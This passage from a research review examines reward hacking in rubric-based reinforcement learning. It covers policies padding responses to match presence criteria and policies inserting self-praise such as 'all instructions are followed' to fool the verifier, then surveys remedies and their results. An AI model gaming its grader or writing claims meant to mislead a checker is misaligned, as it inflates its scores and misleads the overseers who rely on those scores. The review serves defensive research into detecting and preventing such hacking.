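
The researchers attribute this to rubrics that mostly rewarded the presence of content. Criteria such as "lists at least three symptoms" carried 90.2% of the weight, and only 8.6% went to criteria that check for errors or forbid something. No criterion had a negative weight. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble.

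A policy can respond to such a rubric by adding material. In the ibuprofen case, it could add paragraphs on stomach ulcers, kidney damage and other painkillers, because each might match a criterion and none would lower its score. The trained policy's responses grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. The share of presence criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a stock sentence often satisfies those criteria.

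The size of the decline depends partly on the rating instructions. The judges were told to score a long list with several mistakes lower than a short, accurate response. The scale for factual correctness also counted false claims instead of measuring their share, so a longer response with the same error rate would score lower. In a separate analysis, responses that met more presence criteria contained more false claims but not a higher proportion of them. The trained policy may therefore have become much wordier without making errors at a higher rate. No humans compared the two sets of responses, so it is uncertain whether patients or doctors would also prefer the original model's.

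When the same policy answered HealthBench questions, its overall rating fell by only 0.24. The paper links the smaller decline to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to errors and prohibitions. But the policy wasn't trained on those rubrics and the judges didn't use them, so their balance can't explain the difference.

A better verifier reduced even this problem. GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality, made without rubrics, fell by 2.26 points in the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively.

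### Policies that praise their own answers

A policy can also learn to write text aimed at the verifier. When He and colleagues at Meta began training with rubrics, their policy learned to add claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses. A verifier that treats such claims as evidence will mark criteria as met when they aren't.

They responded by adding two criteria to every rubric. The response must be clean, without "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation", and complete, with no cut-off last sentence. Under their all-or-nothing rule, failing either criterion reduces the reward to zero. In a weighted sum over a long rubric, the same two criteria would deter self-praise much less.

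They also report that their fine-tuned verifier, which had matched o3-mini's agreement with human verdicts, was harder to exploit than the same model with prompting alone. The published evidence is one pair of responses to a request for a child's dragon-themed party invitation. The policy trained with the prompted judge wrote an invitation, counted its exclamation points, and then repeatedly rewrote the whole text until the output broke off. The policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier wrote one clean invitation, but it still used ten exclamation points when the request allowed five.

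When asked for five jokes for kindergarteners, a policy trained without the two criteria followed each joke with a note on how it suited the request, then repeated the whole set. The policy trained with them wrote only the jokes. He et al. say that the criteria fully solved the problem of self-praise in their experiments, but they don't report how often either policy praised itself.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the damage that a weakness for self-praise can do. Their test environment, CHERRL, gives a judge a known bias on purpose. One prompted judge scores the response against its rubric, and another checks for a feature such as self-praise. If the feature is present, the reward rises by 0.5:

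$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\, b, \qquad b \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The environment records the clean score separately, so researchers can tell when the policy starts to optimize for the bonus instead of quality. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B policies trained on instruction-following tasks, which were tested on IFBench, and on medical conversations, which were tested on HealthBench.

| Training | IFBench | HealthBench |
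|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean reward | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

With the self-praise bonus, both policies ended up worse than the untrained model. The decline might not have shown up on a general benchmark. On Arena Hard, the instruction-following policy that learned self-praise scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3.

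The policy took much longer to discover some biases than others. On the instruction-following tasks, it began to exploit the bonus for certain words around step 116 and the bonus for self-praise around step 478. Wang and colleagues suggest that a policy finds a bias sooner if the rewarded feature already tends to occur in good responses. Early in training, the odds of self-praise were only about half as high in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones. This explanation is plausible but not established, since it rests on six cases of hacking. Because of these delays, a short trial run can miss biases in a verifier that a longer run would reveal.

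### How well do the remedies work?

Most tests of remedies use medical questions and prompted judges. The table gives the main results, scored out of 100. Higher scores are better, except for false passes.

| Remedy | Measure | Without | With | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger verifier | HealthBench, end of training | 27.7 | 31.6 | Prompted |
| Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each step | HealthBench-Hard, late in training | 28.2 | 30.1 | Prompted |
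| Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each step | ResearchQA, late in training | 50.4 | 57.4 | Prompted |
| Checking criteria with a program where possible | False passes on adversarial responses | 21.2 | 18.0 | Fine-tuned |
| Two judges, with weighting and a filter | HealthBench, compared with the best single judge | 33.9 | 36.4 | Prompted |
| Rubrics refined on excellent responses | HealthBench | 30.0 | 35.1 | Prompted |

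These figures don't rank the remedies, because the policies, graders and versions of HealthBench differ.

#### A stronger verifier

Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison is the most direct because only the verifier changed, and the policy's errors fell by a large factor. GPT-OSS-120B costs substantially more to run than GPT-4o-mini, but a good verifier need not be that large. On fixed medical responses, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on 90.4% of criteria, close to the larger model's 92.1%. Nobody in that study trained a policy against GPT-OSS-20B, so its resistance to exploitation is unknown.

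#### Rubric dropout

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave a new random selection of criteria out of the reward at every step. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time. All responses in a GRPO group are scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. The method always keeps at least three criteria, so it would have no effect on the short ibuprofen rubric.

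On average, leaving out a fraction $f$ of the criteria only shrinks the differences between responses, which GRPO then rescales. What changes is the noise. If $\delta_k$ is the difference between a response's verdict on criterion $k$ and the group's average, and each criterion drops out independently, the variance of the response's advantage before rescaling is

$$f(1-f) \sum_k w_k^2\, \delta_k^2.$$

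Suppose one response leads its group because of a single criterion with weight 6, and another leads by the same margin because of six criteria with weight 1 each. The sum of squared weights is 36 for the first and 6 for the second, so the first gets a much noisier reward. Yang and colleagues present this as motivation for the method, not as a proven explanation of its effect.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, grade the results on separate benchmarks. When training used all the criteria at every step, Claude's score for the 8B model on HealthBench-Hard peaked at 31.2 around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same responses kept rising, reaching 72. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. It still fell 16.4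 points when half of the criteria were left out at each step.

Dropout therefore slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. Stopping training at the right moment would have helped more, since the best ResearchQA score without dropout was 67.5, while the late average with dropout was 57.4. But developers need a trustworthy signal to know when to stop, such as a stronger judge or perhaps the self-internalization gap, and they can use dropout without one. Leaving out 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than leaving out none.

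Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all reward a warning about bleeding and each is dropped independently in half the steps, all three are absent in only one step out of eight. Dropping similar criteria together removes the reward for the warning in half the steps, and this version did better in every comparison.

#### Deterministic checks

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RLR3, a system for questions about images that uses a program to check any criterion that comes down to comparing a value. For a criterion like "states the maximum daily dose", a language model would copy the dose from the response, and a program would compare it with the correct one. The language model is not shown the correct value, because it might copy that instead. The language model judges the remaining criteria itself.

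Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model as a verifier, using reinforcement learning on verdicts from several frontier models. This training raised its accuracy on those models' combined labels from 71.7% to 95.0%. They then tested it on 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 they had built to fool it.

| Responses | Measure | With the program | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Accuracy | 95.0 | 95.3 |
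| No final answer | False passes | 11.5 | 15.1 |
| Irrelevant | False passes | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Plausible but wrong | False passes | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| Adversarial | False passes | 18.0 | 21.2 |

The version without the program looks marginally better on ordinary responses, and its weakness appears only on responses that a policy might find through training. Letting the model read the correct values had a similar effect, raising false passes on adversarial responses to 22.4%. But even the complete system passed nearly one in five adversarial responses, and the test used a fixed set of responses, so a policy could still find others that wrongly pass.

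Policies trained with RLR3 scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher, on average across 15 benchmarks, than those rewarded only for the final answer. That comparison supports using rubrics, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the program.

#### Several judges

*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two judges are harder for a policy to exploit than one, as they should be if they make different mistakes. It used prompted judges that read a whole rubric and give one overall rating. Simply averaging two judges' ratings didn't help. A policy trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone scored 29.6 on HealthBench, one trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 alone scored 33.8, and one trained with their average scored 30.7.

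The researchers got better results by using the judges' uncertainty. They took each judge's expected score on a scale from 1 to 5 and gave it the weight

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + \text{variance}}.$$

A judge that is certain of its score has a weight of 1, and one split evenly between scores of 2 and 4 has a weight of 0.5. If the two judges' ratings are too far apart, the response gets the group's average reward, so the policy learns nothing from it. With both steps, a policy trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as judges beat every policy trained with a single judge on HealthBench. On the difficult science questions of GPQA Diamond, its gain over the best single-judge policy was only 0.6 points and not statistically significant.

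The filter's effect depends on its threshold. In a test on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, one threshold raised the score from 31.4 to 33.0, while the other three lowered it, in one case to 25.1. The researchers chose the best threshold using prompts that are also in the larger test set, which may inflate the final result. GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the grader, but a judge from another model family also ranked the method first.

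An ensemble doesn't remove a bias that all its judges share, and a preference for long responses may be one. After training with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge, 42.9% of responses reached a limit of 4,000 characters, up from 4.2% for the untrained model. A simple length penalty reduced this share to 0.2% and raised the HealthBench score from 29.6 to 31.4. The test cut responses off at about 4,000 characters, so part of the gain may come from fewer responses being cut off.

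#### Rubrics that separate excellent from good

Zhang and colleagues' theory suggests that a rubric should mainly distinguish between the best responses. Their method gives GPT-4.1 two strong responses and the current rubric, and asks it to add criteria that capture the difference. The method then scores a pool of responses with the new rubric and repeats the process with the top two. In one example, two responses about a patient with serious symptoms were tied until this step added a criterion for recommending urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them did.

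The table shows results for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on health questions with GPT-4.1 mini as the verifier. The win rate is against Qwen3-8B, as judged by GPT-4.1.

| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the question alone | 21.7 | 30.0 |
| Refined on one pair of good responses | 22.4 | 29.1 |
| Refined on one pair of excellent responses | 26.5 | 31.6 |
| Refined on four pairs of varied, excellent responses | 34.4 | 35.1 |

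Refining the rubrics with excellent responses helped, but refining them with merely good ones made little difference. In longer runs, the policies trained with the original rubrics peaked early and then got worse, and the refined rubrics delayed this decline. The HealthBench scores are stronger evidence than the win rates because they use physicians' rubrics, whereas GPT-4.1 both wrote the training rubrics and judged the win rates.

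Refining a rubric this way may not fix the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found. The most common change to the health rubrics was to require explicit statements or justifications (16.7% of changes), while 6.6% introduced penalties or prohibitions. A developer who wants shorter and more accurate responses will probably have to add criteria for these qualities deliberately.

#### Tests with fine-tuned verifiers

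Only the AdvancedIF and RLR3 experiments used fine-tuned verifiers, and neither measured exploitation over the course of training. AdvancedIF provides individual examples, and RLR3 provides error rates on fixed responses. Fine-tuning could make a verifier harder to fool, because developers can train it on the errors they find, or easier to fool, if the policy learns to write responses unlike any in the verifier's training data.

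Developers can use the exploitation rate to check which of these is happening. Every few dozen steps, a stronger judge or a human expert would review a sample of the criteria the verifier has newly credited. The credits they reject would be useful training examples for the next version of the verifier, because they come from the kind of response the current policy has learned to write.
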